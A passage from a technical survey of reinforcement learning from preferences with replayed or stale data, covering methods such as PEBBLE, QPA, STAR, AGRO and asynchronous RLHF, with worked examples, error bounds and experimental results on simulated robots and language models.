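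Gu and colleagues also bounded the bias. Let $\pi_k$ be the current policy, $\pi$ the policy after the update, and $\mu$ the policy that filled the buffer. The true return of $\pi$ differs from the value that the mixed objective assigns to it by at most

$$\frac{\nu\,\delta}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\nu\,\epsilon\sqrt{D(\pi_k,\mu)} \;+\; \zeta\sqrt{D(\pi,\pi_k)}\Big),$$

where $D$ is the largest KL divergence between two policies in any situation and $\gamma$ is the discount.

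- The term with $\delta$ comes from the critic, and $\delta$ is the largest error in its advantage estimates. A perfect critic would remove this term.
- The term with $\epsilon$ comes from the buffer. An old policy visited different situations from the ones the current policy meets, and the cost grows with the distance between the two. Here $\epsilon$ is the largest average advantage, in any situation, that the critic attributes to the new policy.
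- The term with $\zeta$, the true counterpart of $\epsilon$, remains even at $\nu = 0$. An on-policy update also judges the new policy by situations that the current one visited, so it becomes unreliable if the step is large.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of the bracket is 19,800, so the bound is more useful for showing what the bias depends on than for estimating its size.

The experiments used predefined rewards on four simulated robot tasks, with three runs each. At $\nu = 0.2$, the method beat TRPO, the on-policy predecessor of PPO, on all four. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it scored 4,237 against 1,520. Gu and colleagues write that this setting also consistently beat Q-Prop, their earlier method, which uses a critic only to reduce noise. In their table, however, the plain version beat Q-Prop on Ant (4,237 against 3,374) but lost to it on HalfCheetah (3,356 against 4,178),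 and a version with extra noise reduction lost to it on Walker.

The effect of old situations also varied by task. With $\nu = 1$, taking situations from the buffer instead of the latest batch raised the HalfCheetah score from 2,962 to 4,767 but lowered the Walker score from 2,704 to 805. On Ant, performance at $\nu = 1$ fell sharply when random noise added for exploration pushed the robot's behaviour far from the policy's own, as expected from the $\epsilon$ term.

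With a learned reward, both gradients would depend on the same reward model. An error in that model would distort the policy update at every value of $\nu$, and the bound above would not account for this error.

### Replaying recent batches in PPO

*Enhancing PPO with Trajectory-Aware Hybrid Policies* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces HP3O, a method that reuses some of the behaviour PPO normally discards. HP3O stores complete attempts at the task in a small buffer, where each new attempt replaces the oldest. It trains on batches containing the highest-return attempt and a random selection of the others, using ordinary clipped PPO steps. (Hybrid replay, covered in the next section, instead draws partly on all stored experience.) A variant, HP3O+, computes advantages relative to the best stored attempt, so an action earns credit only for improving on it.

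Over five runs of a million steps on simulated control tasks with given rewards, HP3O and HP3O+ generally matched or beat PPO and took about as long to run. SAC reached higher final returns on most tasks but ran much more slowly. Liu and colleagues expect trouble where rewards are rare, since a lucky success may leave the buffer before the policy has learned much from it. With a learned reward, an attempt that exploits a fault in the reward model could look like the best one and enter every batch until it left the buffer.

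HP3O changes several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much the old data contribute. Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues isolated that effect in *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) by changing little else. They trained PPO's policy on the latest few batches instead of only the latest one, and compared two ways of weighting the samples.

In the previous section's example, the probability of action A rose from 0.2 to 0.6. The usual weight is therefore $0.6/0.2 = 3$ for an old A and 1 for a fresh A. The alternative weight is the current probability divided by the average probability under all the policies in the window. The average for A is 0.4, so every A gets $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$, whichever policy produced it. Every B gets $0.4/0.6 \approx 0.67$.

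Both schemes give the right answer on average. Suppose each policy supplies ten samples in proportion to its probabilities, for a total of eight As and twelve Bs. Mixture weights then give A the correct share, $(8 \times 1.5)/20 = 0.6$. The effective sample size is 17.1, compared with 13.3 for separate weights. At the start of an update, mixture weights also cannot exceed the number of policies in the window, because the current policy is one of them. If the old probability of A had been 0.001, its separate weight would be 600 and its mixture weight just under 2.

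If A is a good action, PPO clips any sample of it whose weight exceeds 1.2, so that sample doesn't affect the update. PPO therefore clips the old As under either scheme, and with mixture weights it also clips the fresh As, because all the As then have a weight of 1.5. The mixture can help when consecutive policies are closer than this, as they usually are. If the probability of A rose from 0.44 to 0.55, an old A would have a separate weight of 1.25, which PPO would clip, but a mixture weight of 1.11, which it would not.

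The table shows average final scores over ten runs with given rewards. All methods used the same number of environment steps. The replay methods kept PPO's mini-batch size, so a window of four batches meant four times as many policy updates.

| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,430 | 2,530 | 4,330 |
| PPO with four times as many passes | 682 | 1,190 | 4,840 |
| Window of 4, separate weights | 3,740 | 3,220 | 5,960 |
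| Window of 4, mixture weights | 3,230 | 3,110 | 6,170 |
| Window of 8, separate weights | 3,650 | 2,130 | 5,870 |
| Window of 8, mixture weights | 2,660 | 2,120 | 5,720 |

A window of four improved on PPO in every column. Extra passes over the newest batch did not produce the same gain and ruined training on two tasks, so the benefit came from the older data, not just from more updates. When Montenegro and colleagues enlarged the mini-batches to keep the number of updates equal, a window of four still helped on all three tasks. Neither weighting scheme was reliably better than the other.

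With a window of eight, performance on Hopper was worse than with plain PPO. In that run, each mini-batch of 64 contained only eight fresh samples, and the policy took 2,560 steps per round instead of 320. Montenegro and colleagues also suspect outdated advantages, because they stored each advantage when they collected the sample and never recomputed it. Their theoretical bound includes a penalty for this, which grows as the policies in the window differ more. Later updates can't reduce the penalty because those policies are already fixed.

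Stored advantages would be a bigger problem with human preferences, because they would depend on an old reward model as well as an old critic. After relabelling the rewards, the system would also have to recompute the advantages.

### One target for data from any source

Importance weights are awkward for language models because long responses produce extreme ones. A different family of updates avoids them by starting, like DPO, from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which rearranges to

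$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \beta\log Z(x).$$

The right-hand side depends on the prompt but not the response. So for the best policy, the left-hand side is the same for every response to a given prompt, whether a person, an old policy or the current policy wrote it. In the earlier two-response example with rewards of 2 and 1 and $\beta = 1$, the left-hand side is $2 - 0.38 = 1.62$ for the first response and $1 + 0.62 = 1.62$ for the second.

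Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) turned this equality into a training loss in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*. Their method, AGRO, replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, computes the left-hand side for several responses to the same prompt, and minimises the variance of those values. They prove that only the best policy brings the variance to zero, as long as the data source can produce every response that the reference model can.

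Running the ordinary policy gradient on old responses fails even with the KL penalty, and the two-response example shows why. Let $p$ be the policy's probability for the better response and $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log odds, and suppose that the two responses appear equally often in the old data. The updates change $z$ by the following amounts.

| Update | Push on $z$ | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
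| Policy gradient, fresh data | $p(1-p)(1-z)$ | $z = 1$, so $p = 0.73$ |
| Policy gradient, old data | $\tfrac14 - p(1-p)\,z$ | never |
| AGRO, old data | $\tfrac14(1-z)$ | $z = 1$, so $p = 0.73$ |

With fresh data, the reward and penalty terms both shrink as the policy settles on one response. With old data, the reward term stays at 0.25 because the data never change. The penalty term $p(1-p)z$ never exceeds 0.224, so it can't balance the reward term, and $p$ climbs towards 1. Tang and colleagues saw a related failure in a small simulated problem with data from the starting model, where the policy gradient didn't reach the best policy but AGRO converged to it.

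In their language-model experiments, Tang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct maths answer and 0 otherwise. When Llama 3 8B trained only on responses from the starting model, AGRO reached a higher peak than the penalised policy gradient, and a policy gradient with no penalty collapsed. When replayed responses replaced fresh ones half the time, however, AGRO and the ordinary policy gradient did about equally well. The correction apparently matters most when nearly all the data are old. They warn that AGRO can still become unstable in extreme off-policy training.

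AGRO removes $Z(x)$ by comparing responses to the same prompt. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, estimate it instead. Before training, the reference model writes $K$ responses to each prompt, and the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over them gives an estimate $\hat Z(x)$, which then stays fixed. Each response $y$ gets a target for its log probability,

$$t(x,y) = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log\hat Z(x),$$

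and training minimises $(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - t(x,y))^2$. For the better response in the example, the target is $-0.69 + 2 - 1.62 = -0.31$, the logarithm of 0.73. Nothing in the formula refers to the policy that wrote the response, so one buffer can hold another model's solutions (right or wrong), the reference model's attempts, and everything the learner has written. The source of the data still affects the result, because it determines which responses appear and how often, and a real network cannot fit every target exactly.

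Cheng and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on about 16,000 maths problems, with rewards based on an answer key. The main methods they compared used the same number of generated responses and updates. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 41.8% when the method trained only on the newest responses and 44.6% when it used every source. The usual approach, supervised fine-tuning followed by on-policy reinforcement learning, reached 42.2%.

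They also varied how much of its own history the learner kept, leaving the other sources unchanged. Accuracy was 43.1% with only the latest round, 43.3% with four rounds, 43.6% with sixteen and 44.6% with all of them. In this single-run comparison, old data kept helping well past the point where they hurt PPO on Hopper, probably because a response's target stays valid when the policy changes, while PPO's ratios and stored advantages go out of date.

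Estimating the fixed target leaves fewer responses for the policy's own attempts. Of the 40 responses generated per prompt, 24 went into estimating $\hat Z$ (and also served as training data), leaving 16 for the policy. With 8 for the estimate and 32 for the policy, accuracy fell to 37.2%, though this change also made training start earlier.

Cheng and colleagues ran one test with learned preferences, training on prompts from HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of human comparisons, with an existing reward model. As scored by a language-model judge, their method had a win rate of 8.1% on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 7.5% for PPO, and a score of 6.91 on MT-Bench, against 6.35. These results are encouraging but don't separate the effect of using old data from the effect of changing the loss. The reward model also stayed fixed. If new labels changed it, the system would have to rescore the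 stored responses and recompute $\hat Z$, which takes compute but doesn't require generating new responses.

*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) also reports that an off-policy method matched or beat a standard on-policy one on competition maths and code while needing fewer samples. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) uses a closely related consistency loss with a replay buffer, and its experiments include preference tuning as well as maths. The method trained at least four times as fast as strong baselines and performed better.

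### Why language-model data are often slightly old

Developers who want on-policy training often still accept slightly old data, because waiting for new responses leaves hardware idle. In the simplest setup, the model generates a batch of responses, trains on it, and repeats, so each stage has to wait for the other. One very long response can delay a whole batch, which is a common problem with reasoning models, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

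Asynchronous training generates samples and updates the policy at the same time, on separate processors. While the learner updates the policy on one batch, a copy of the policy generates the next. Each batch is therefore at least one update old, by design, when the learner receives it. This saves time but does not reduce the number of labels or samples needed.

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, measured how much older data harms training when the reward is learned from preferences. A large reward model, acting as the simulated rater, labelled pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They fitted a smaller reward model to those labels, trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it, and used the simulated rater to evaluate the results. To control the age of the data, they generated $N$ mini-batches at a time and then made $N$ updates. Every update was on-policy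 with $N = 1$, while with $N = 64$ the policy generated new text only four times in 256 updates.

PPO performed best at $N = 1$, almost as well at $N = 2$, and much worse as $N$ grew further. Online DPO, which here trained on fresh pairs ranked by the reward model, degraded less and was the only method that still learned reasonably well at $N = 64$. Fine-tuning only on the better of two responses was much less robust, so online DPO's robustness may come from contrasting a good response with a bad one. Using a larger policy made training more robust to old data, but using a larger reward model did not.

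Noukhovitch and colleagues then ran online DPO in a truly asynchronous system, training on data one update old. It matched the quality of synchronous training and finished about 25% faster with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. For a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B, training was about 40% faster.

### How much delay is tolerable?

How far the policy moves between writing a response and training on it depends on the learning rate as well as the number of updates. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. GRPO is a variant of PPO that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The generator received new weights every 8, 16 or 32 updates, and the only correction for old data was GRPO's usual clipped weights. The models were trained on maths problems with an answer key. The table shows when training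 collapsed, meaning that the reward suddenly dropped. The results were identical for Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

| Updates between new weights | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | update 32 | update 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | update 32 | update 64 | update 160 | stable |
| 32 | update 32 | update 64 | update 160 | update 320 |

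Stability depended on the product of the interval and the learning rate. Every run in the table with a product of at most $1.6\times10^{-6}$ was stable, and every run at $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or above collapsed. Longer runs at an interval of 32 narrowed the gap between these values, since training remained stable for about 1,400 updates with a product of $2.56\times10^{-6}$. Doubling the interval therefore requires roughly halving the learning rate.

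Among the runs that collapsed, the time of collapse depended only on the learning rate. At an interval of 16, lowering the rate from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $2\times10^{-7}$ delayed collapse from update 64 to update 160. Until a run collapses, its reward and test accuracy can both keep rising. These times are approximate, because Song and colleagues could detect a collapse only when the generator received new weights, and most settings had a single run. The timing also depends on the model. Qwen3-8B, trained on different maths problems, took twice as long to collapse at the same learning rates.

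Corrections can extend the limit considerably. *Stable Asynchrony* automatically lowers the learning rate when a batch's effective sample size falls, and subtracts a baseline chosen to minimise noise. With both changes, training for maths and reasoning tasks stayed stable on data 128 updates old. How the data become old also matters. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) found that repeated passes over the same responses destabilised training more than splitting one large fresh batch into many updates, though the two effects added up. In Montenegro and colleagues' work with robots, extra passes over one batch also did more harm than replaying several batches.

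These limits all come from tasks with reliable rewards. With a learned reward model, overoptimisation could hide a slow deterioration.

Some of the delay is also avoidable. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a pipeline in which generation and training overlap but every response comes from the current policy. The generators pass finished responses to the learner while others are in progress, and the paper proves that their order of arrival does not affect whether training is on-policy. It reports substantial speed-ups with about the same training results.

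## How do robot learners manage with few labels?

Robot learners manage with few labels mainly by using each label in more of the training. They rescore all stored behaviour whenever new labels arrive, request labels on the robot's current behaviour, and keep the policy from exploiting a reward model trained on few comparisons. Most of the evidence comes from two sets of simulated tasks. In the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), bodies such as a two-legged Walker or a four-legged Quadruped learn to stand, walk or run, and score up to 1,000 per attempt. In Meta-world, a robot arm opens doors or presses buttons, and is scored by how often it succeeds. Simulated raters judge clips by each task's built-in reward formula, which is hidden from the learner and also provides the final score.

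### Exploring before the first label, rescoring after each batch

A robot with a random policy mostly twitches and falls over, so a rater can hardly judge which of two clips of it is better. PEBBLE therefore begins with 10,000 steps of unsupervised pre-training, in which the robot receives no labels and is rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. Lee and colleagues set this reward to the logarithm of the distance between the robot's current situation and its $k$-th nearest neighbour among those stored. The reward is 0.69 at a distance of 2 and −2.30 at a distance of 0.1, so the robot gets more reward by moving away from poses it has already tried.

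From then on, at regular intervals, the system picks pairs of clips from the buffer, collects labels for them and refits the reward model. SAC trains the policy in between, and relabelling keeps the stored rewards up to date. Suppose the reward model gave 0.2 to a step in which the Walker pushed off with its left leg, and gives the same step 0.7 after it is refitted with new labels. Relabelling overwrites only the reward, because the situation, the action and the next situation are still correct. If the next situation has a value of 30 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the critic's target for the step rises from $0.2 + 29.7 = 29.9$ to $0.7 + 29.7 = 30.4$.

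Without relabelling, identical steps from before and after the reward model was refit would have different targets, and the critic would learn a value between them. Even with relabelling, the critic adjusts gradually, because each target depends on the critic's own estimate for the next situation. If the new model raised the reward by 0.5 at every step, for example, all values would have to rise by $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$, where 0.99 is the discount factor. Relabelling also makes the pre-training data useful, since the reward model can score that early exploration too.

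Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO, their PPO-based version of Christiano and colleagues' method. On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE had up to 1,400 labels and Preference PPO up to 2,100, with ten runs each. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with more labels. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six Meta-world tasks, but with 2,500 to 50,000 labels.

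The two methods differed in pre-training and in how they chose clips, as well as in the learning algorithm. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) ran a fairer comparison in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based learning, by giving both methods pre-training and the same way of choosing clips. PEBBLE still did better in most environments, by a wide margin on the arm tasks, which suggests that off-policy learning accounts for much of its advantage.

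Lee and colleagues separated the effects of PEBBLE's two additions in an ablation on Quadruped-walk with 1,400 labels. Relabelling improved performance substantially, and adding pre-training then raised both the speed of learning and the final score. They report these results only as learning curves. Pre-training also helped Preference PPO on two of the three locomotion tasks, although PPO, unlike PEBBLE, cannot keep training on the exploration data.

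### Requesting labels on recent behaviour

PEBBLE can use labels on behaviour the robot no longer shows. Such a label may improve the reward model overall without helping the current policy. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed this on a small navigation task in which a point learns to cross a plane with only eight labels. Two common ways of choosing clips, at random and by how much several reward models disagree, both often picked clips from places the current policy no longer visited. Choosing recent clips led to faster learning.

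Their method, Query-Policy Alignment (QPA), adds a small buffer of recent attempts to PEBBLE. It works as follows.

1. The robot acts, and the system stores each step both in the full buffer and in the recent buffer. The recent buffer holds the last 10 attempts on most tasks, and 30 or 60 on the arm tasks.
2. At fixed intervals, the system picks random pairs of clips from the recent buffer and requests labels on them.
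3. The reward model trains on all labels so far, old ones included. The system cuts each labelled pair of 50-step clips into 20 pairs of shorter snippets, which keep the original label.
4. The system relabels the full buffer.
5. SAC trains on batches drawn half from the recent buffer and half from the full one. This is hybrid replay.
6. After the last label, training returns to uniform sampling from the full buffer.

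Hybrid replay draws half of each batch from recent attempts and half from the full buffer, which gives recent attempts much more weight than uniform sampling does. If the full buffer holds 500 attempts, the latest ten supply 2% of each batch under uniform sampling and 51% under hybrid replay. A step from a recent attempt is then 51 times as likely to appear as a step from an old one. The recent buffer needs no extra environment steps, because the robot produced those attempts for training anyway.

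#### An error bound

Hu and colleagues use a bound to explain why both changes should help. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's average error per step, and let $\alpha$ be the critic's average error in estimating the values that the learned reward implies. Both averages run over the behaviour of the current policy. The critic's average error about the true values is then at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha.$$

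With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the first term is 1. If $\alpha = 0.5$, the total is 1.5, which is small for a robot that receives a reward of 0.8 per step and so has true values near 80. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the total would be 10.5. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies reward errors by 100, so it helps to collect labels in the regions the policy visits often. Recent queries are meant to reduce $\epsilon$ there, and hybrid replay is meant to reduce $\alpha$.

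The proof compares the values under the true and the learned reward. At any step, they differ by at most the reward error at that step plus $\gamma$ times the difference at the next step. The proof treats the average difference $D$ as the same at the next step, which gives $D \le \epsilon + \gamma D$ and hence $D \le \epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The two averages are equal only if one step of the policy and the dynamics leaves the distribution of situations and actions unchanged. This is nearly true for a robot that has walked steadily for a long time, but not for one that has just started from a standstill.

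The distribution that reinforcement learning theory often uses, which weights step $t$ in proportion to $\gamma^t$, fails this condition. For that distribution, the same argument bounds only the average difference at the start of an attempt:

$$(1-\gamma)\,D_{\text{start}} \le \epsilon.$$

The bound also does not cover actions the policy does not yet take, and the policy can improve only if the critic ranks some of those actions correctly.

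#### Results and their spread

In the main experiments, a simulated rater always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The table shows final scores for DMControl tasks and success rates for Door-unlock, as means and standard deviations over five seeds and repeated evaluations. SURF, a competing method, uses the reward model's confident predictions to label extra pairs.

| Task | Labels | SAC, true reward | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
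|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 60 | 949 ± 22 | 205 ± 103 | 544 ± 105 | 672 ± 129 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 949 ± 22 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 |
| Walker-walk | 150 | 949 ± 22 | 571 ± 168 | 830 ± 38 | 862 ± 128 |
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 812 ± 60 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 |
| Quadruped-run | 1,000 | 660 ± 129 | 410 ± 114 | 431 ± 94 | 496 ± 139 |
| Humanoid-stand | 5,000 | 503 ± 86 | 28 ± 44 | 45 ± 78 | 79 ± 89 |
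| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 503 ± 86 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 |
| Door-unlock | 2,000 | 100% ± 0 | 74% ± 38 | 51% ± 38 | 80% ± 38 |

QPA has the highest average of the preference-based methods in every row, but the strength of the evidence varies widely. On Walker-walk with 100 labels, QPA leads PEBBLE by 414 points, which is more than four standard errors if the standard deviations reflect the spread between seeds. QPA with 100 labels also beat PEBBLE with 150. On Door-unlock, the lead is 6 percentage points, about a quarter of a standard error, so it could easily be chance. SURF and QPA are nearly level on Walker-walk with 150 labels.

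With 5,000 labels, every method failed on Humanoid-stand. With 10,000, all learned a good part of the task, and QPA came close to SAC. A hard task evidently requires a minimum amount of information, however well a method uses its labels.

QPA sometimes learned faster than SAC did with the true reward, for example early in training on the Quadruped tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest this may be because a reward learned from whole clips contains longer-term information that a per-step formula lacks.

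#### Which change does the work?

Hu and colleagues added the parts of QPA to PEBBLE one at a time. Adding only recent queries clearly improved performance on Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run. Adding only hybrid replay gave slight gains on some tasks. Using both worked better than using either alone, and cutting labeled segments into snippets usually helped a little more. The paper plots these results as curves without numbers, which show the order of the effects but not their size.

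The order is consistent with the bound, because hybrid replay makes the critic more accurate about the learned reward on recent behaviour. If the reward model is wrong about that behaviour, the critic just learns the wrong values more precisely.

In tests that varied one setting of QPA at a time, removing hybrid replay reduced performance, but drawing 80% of each batch from the recent buffer worked about as well as drawing half. Taking 20% or 50% of the queries from the entire buffer also reduced performance. The recent buffer can be too small, because clips from very few attempts are similar and comparing them yields less information.

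The headline comparison of 803 with 389 on Walker-walk therefore combines three changes. The two methods may also differ less in the age of the attempts they query than the idea suggests. Hu and colleagues list a query buffer of 100 for PEBBLE, compared with 10 for QPA on most tasks, so PEBBLE's queries probably came from the last 100 attempts, not from the whole of training.

### Values that come out too high

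Having few labels also makes the critic less accurate. The actor tends to choose actions whose value the critic overestimates, and the critic's targets then spread the error to earlier steps. An inaccurate reward model adds further errors.

Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, address both sources of error. The first remedy concerns the reward model. The usual loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and the rejected clip grows, so a network that already ranks 100 labelled pairs correctly can always lower its loss by exaggerating the differences. STAR replaces each certain label with a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ for the preferred clip, a technique called label smoothing. The loss is then lowest at a finite gap,

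$$r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected}) = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

which is 2.2 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 4.6 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Tasks with fewer labels did best with more smoothing.

The second remedy is an extra critic that uses only actions in the buffer. Suppose a step has a reward of 1, and the robot has tried two actions in the situation that follows, with values of 4 and 5. The ordinary critic mistakenly gives a third, untried action a value of 9. If the actor selects that action, the ordinary target is $1 + 0.99 \times 9 = 9.91$. The extra critic's target is at most $1 + 0.99 \times 5 = 5.95$. STAR then penalises the policy for moving far from the actions that the extra critic rates highly, which keeps the policy closer to the data. QPA instead changes which data it trains on, so that they are closer to the policy.

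On Cheetah-run, the critic overestimated the true values by 7% in STAR, 32% in SURF, and 25% in MRN, which adjusts the reward model according to how well the critic performs. These percentages compare values under a learned reward with returns under the true one. Preference comparisons do not fix the zero point of a learned reward, so some of the gap may come from the reward model's scale rather than the critic.

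Across six simulated tasks, with 100 to 4,000 labels and five runs each, STAR's average score was 94% of what SAC achieved with the true reward, compared with 70% for MRN and 53% for PEBBLE. On the Meta-world tasks, STAR equalled SAC on average, but neither succeeded every time, as STAR's success rates in the ablation below show.

| Version of STAR | Cheetah-run score | Window-open success | Sweep-into success |
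|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 714 | 65% | 81% |
| Without label smoothing | 609 | 50% | 60% |
| Without the policy penalty | 580 | 41% | 51% |
| Without either | 492 | 10% | 42% |

Each remedy helped on all three tasks, and the penalty mattered somewhat more. Bai and colleagues did not compare STAR with QPA. The two methods change different parts of the system, so one could combine them, but neither paper tests that.

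STAR grew out of SEER, which is built on the same two ideas (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation*). For tasks with a limited set of actions, such as the puzzle game Sokoban, SEER stores experience as a graph in which the points are situations and the arrows between them are actions the learner has tried. When SEER computes a value, it takes the maximum only over existing arrows, so an untried action cannot inflate the value.

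### Preferences without a reward model

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, drop the reward model, as DPO does, but keep a replay buffer. Their Dual-Feedback Actor learns from comparisons between two actions in the same situation. It treats the policy's own probabilities as a prediction of the choice:

$$P(a^+ \succ a^- \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a^+ \mid s)^{\eta}}{\pi(a^+ \mid s)^{\eta} + \pi(a^- \mid s)^{\eta}}.$$

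If the policy gives the two actions probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 0.75 at $\eta = 1$ and 0.9 at $\eta = 2$. Training raises the predicted probability of the choices raters made. Unlike DPO, the method uses no reference model.

When numerical rewards are available, the system can create its own comparisons from stored experience. It picks a stored situation and compares the action the robot took there with the action from the most similar stored situation. The action with the higher value under the current critic is preferred. Because the comparison uses the current critic's values, the update needs no importance weights, even if the actions are old.

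Khorasani and colleagues prove that their loss leads to SAC's best policy if raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, applied to the best policy's action values. The proof resembles the derivation of DPO, with action values in place of rewards. The theorem does not directly cover the comparisons the system creates, because in those the action with the higher value is always preferred, however small the difference.

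In simulation, the method matched or exceeded SAC on six control tasks. These tests used true rewards to create the comparisons, so they show that the update works with replayed data but not that it saves human labels. The evidence for learning from preferences alone comes from a small grid world with random transitions, where the method beat approaches that fit a reward model. People may find single actions harder to judge than clips, since they must predict where each action would lead.

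### Physical robots: takeovers as preferences

Besides comparing clips, a person can correct a physical robot by taking control of it. In two methods from 2026, an operator watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. Each takeover yields two actions for the same situation, with the operator's treated as preferred and the policy's as rejected.

Such a pair differs from what this report calls a label. The operator has to watch throughout and choose when to supply a good action, instead of only ranking two behaviours. Both methods also get a reward for completing the task, so they do not have to infer the goal from preferences, and their results cannot be compared with results from 100 or 1,000 labels.

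Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, address a problem with how training assigns credit. When an operator rescues a robot that has drifted off course and the task succeeds, ordinary training passes the final reward back through the whole attempt, including the drift. Their method, PACT, trains a small network on 20 demonstrations per task to estimate progress, and uses it to find a stretch before the takeover in which progress fell. If the critic values the policy's action at 0.6 and the operator's at 0.5, it wrongly ranks the policy's action higher by 0.1. PACT lowers the critic's targets along the bad stretch, by about 0.005 at its start and by the full 0.1 at its end. A second loss pulls the policy towards the operator's action.

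On five tasks with a physical arm, including inserting a block and moving a part between pegs, PACT had an average success rate of 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL, an earlier method that also learns from takeovers. PACT also reduced the share of steps under the operator's control from 47.1% to 32.3% and the average training time from 81 to 63 minutes. Success rose most on the peg task, from 10% to 62.5%. On the insertion task after 30 minutes, success was 90% with the full method, 80% without the loss on the policy and 60% without the correction to the critic.

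PACT's correction overshoots, because on the bad stretches its critic underestimated returns on all five tasks, whereas HIL-SERL's overestimated them. PACT's error was larger on four of the tasks. Performance still improved, perhaps because low values for bad actions do little harm to a policy that should avoid them.

*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies how strongly takeovers influence the policy. A network called a gate learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each situation. Where the operator took over, the weight's target is $\sigma(Q_{\text{operator}} - Q_{\text{policy}})$, the logistic function of the value of the operator's action minus the value of the policy's action. The target is 0.88 if the operator's action is better by 2, 0.5 if the two are equal, and 0.12 if the policy's action has become better by 2. Elsewhere, training pushes the weight towards 0, so the operator's preferences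 do not influence the policy in situations they were not about.

On a physical arm, the resulting policies pressed a bell in 100% of trials without help, pushed a ball to its target in 70% and moved a sandbag in 68%. HIL-SERL reached 98%, 36% and 16%. SILRI, which imitates the operator's actions more directly, reached 100%, 46% and 66%, so the advantage over it is clear only for the ball. Mo and colleagues also tested less precise help on the sandbag task, with the operator only steering the robot away from danger. Success fell to 52% with their method and to 30% with SILRI. Training on the operator's preferences alone, without reinforcement learning from the task reward, gave only 34% success on the bell task.

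Both methods draw half of each training batch from the robot's own experience and half from human data. The human data consists of demonstrations in PACT, and of demonstrations and takeovers in OHP-RL. This resembles hybrid replay, but divides the data by source instead of age. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, HIL-SERL used the same split as PACT, so the split does not explain PACT's gains.

### How far can simulated raters stand in for people?

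Most results with few labels rely on a rater that never errs. B-Pref tests what happens when the rater can err. Lee and colleagues built six simulated raters from the same hidden reward.

| Rater | How it responds |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always prefers the clip with the higher total reward |
| Noisy | Chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
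| Skipping | Declines to answer if neither clip is good enough |
| Indifferent | Calls the clips equal if their totals are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the one after it |

The short-sighted rater almost ignores the start of a 50-step clip, since the first step has only 0.6% of the last step's weight.

PEBBLE and Preference PPO performed well with the perfect, skipping and indifferent raters. On Quadruped-walk, they did better with the skipping and indifferent raters than with the perfect one, perhaps because forcing a choice between near-equal clips trains the reward model on a difference that hardly exists. Both methods often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken raters. A learner that needs 100 perfect labels may therefore need considerably more labels from people.

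Lee and colleagues tested label smoothing on Walker-walk with 500 labels from the mistake-prone rater and found that it made little difference. STAR's gains from smoothing came with correct labels and mostly smaller label budgets, where the problem was overconfidence.

B-Pref tests one fault at a time, but a person may be noisy, short-sighted and tired at once. All six raters also judge by the reward formula that later scores the robot, and people may want something the formula leaves out. In Lee and colleagues' PEBBLE experiments, a Walker trained on the built-in reward got top scores by walking on one leg. With 200 labels from the researchers, it learned to walk on two. Hu and colleagues noticed that their simulated rater preferred a Cheetah that lay down while still sliding forwards to one that stood still, a preference people would not usually share. Human raters have also taught skills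 for which no formula existed. PEBBLE learned a backflip from 50 human labels, and STAR learned a marching gait and a high jump from 50 each. Without a formula, however, these skills have no score for comparing methods.

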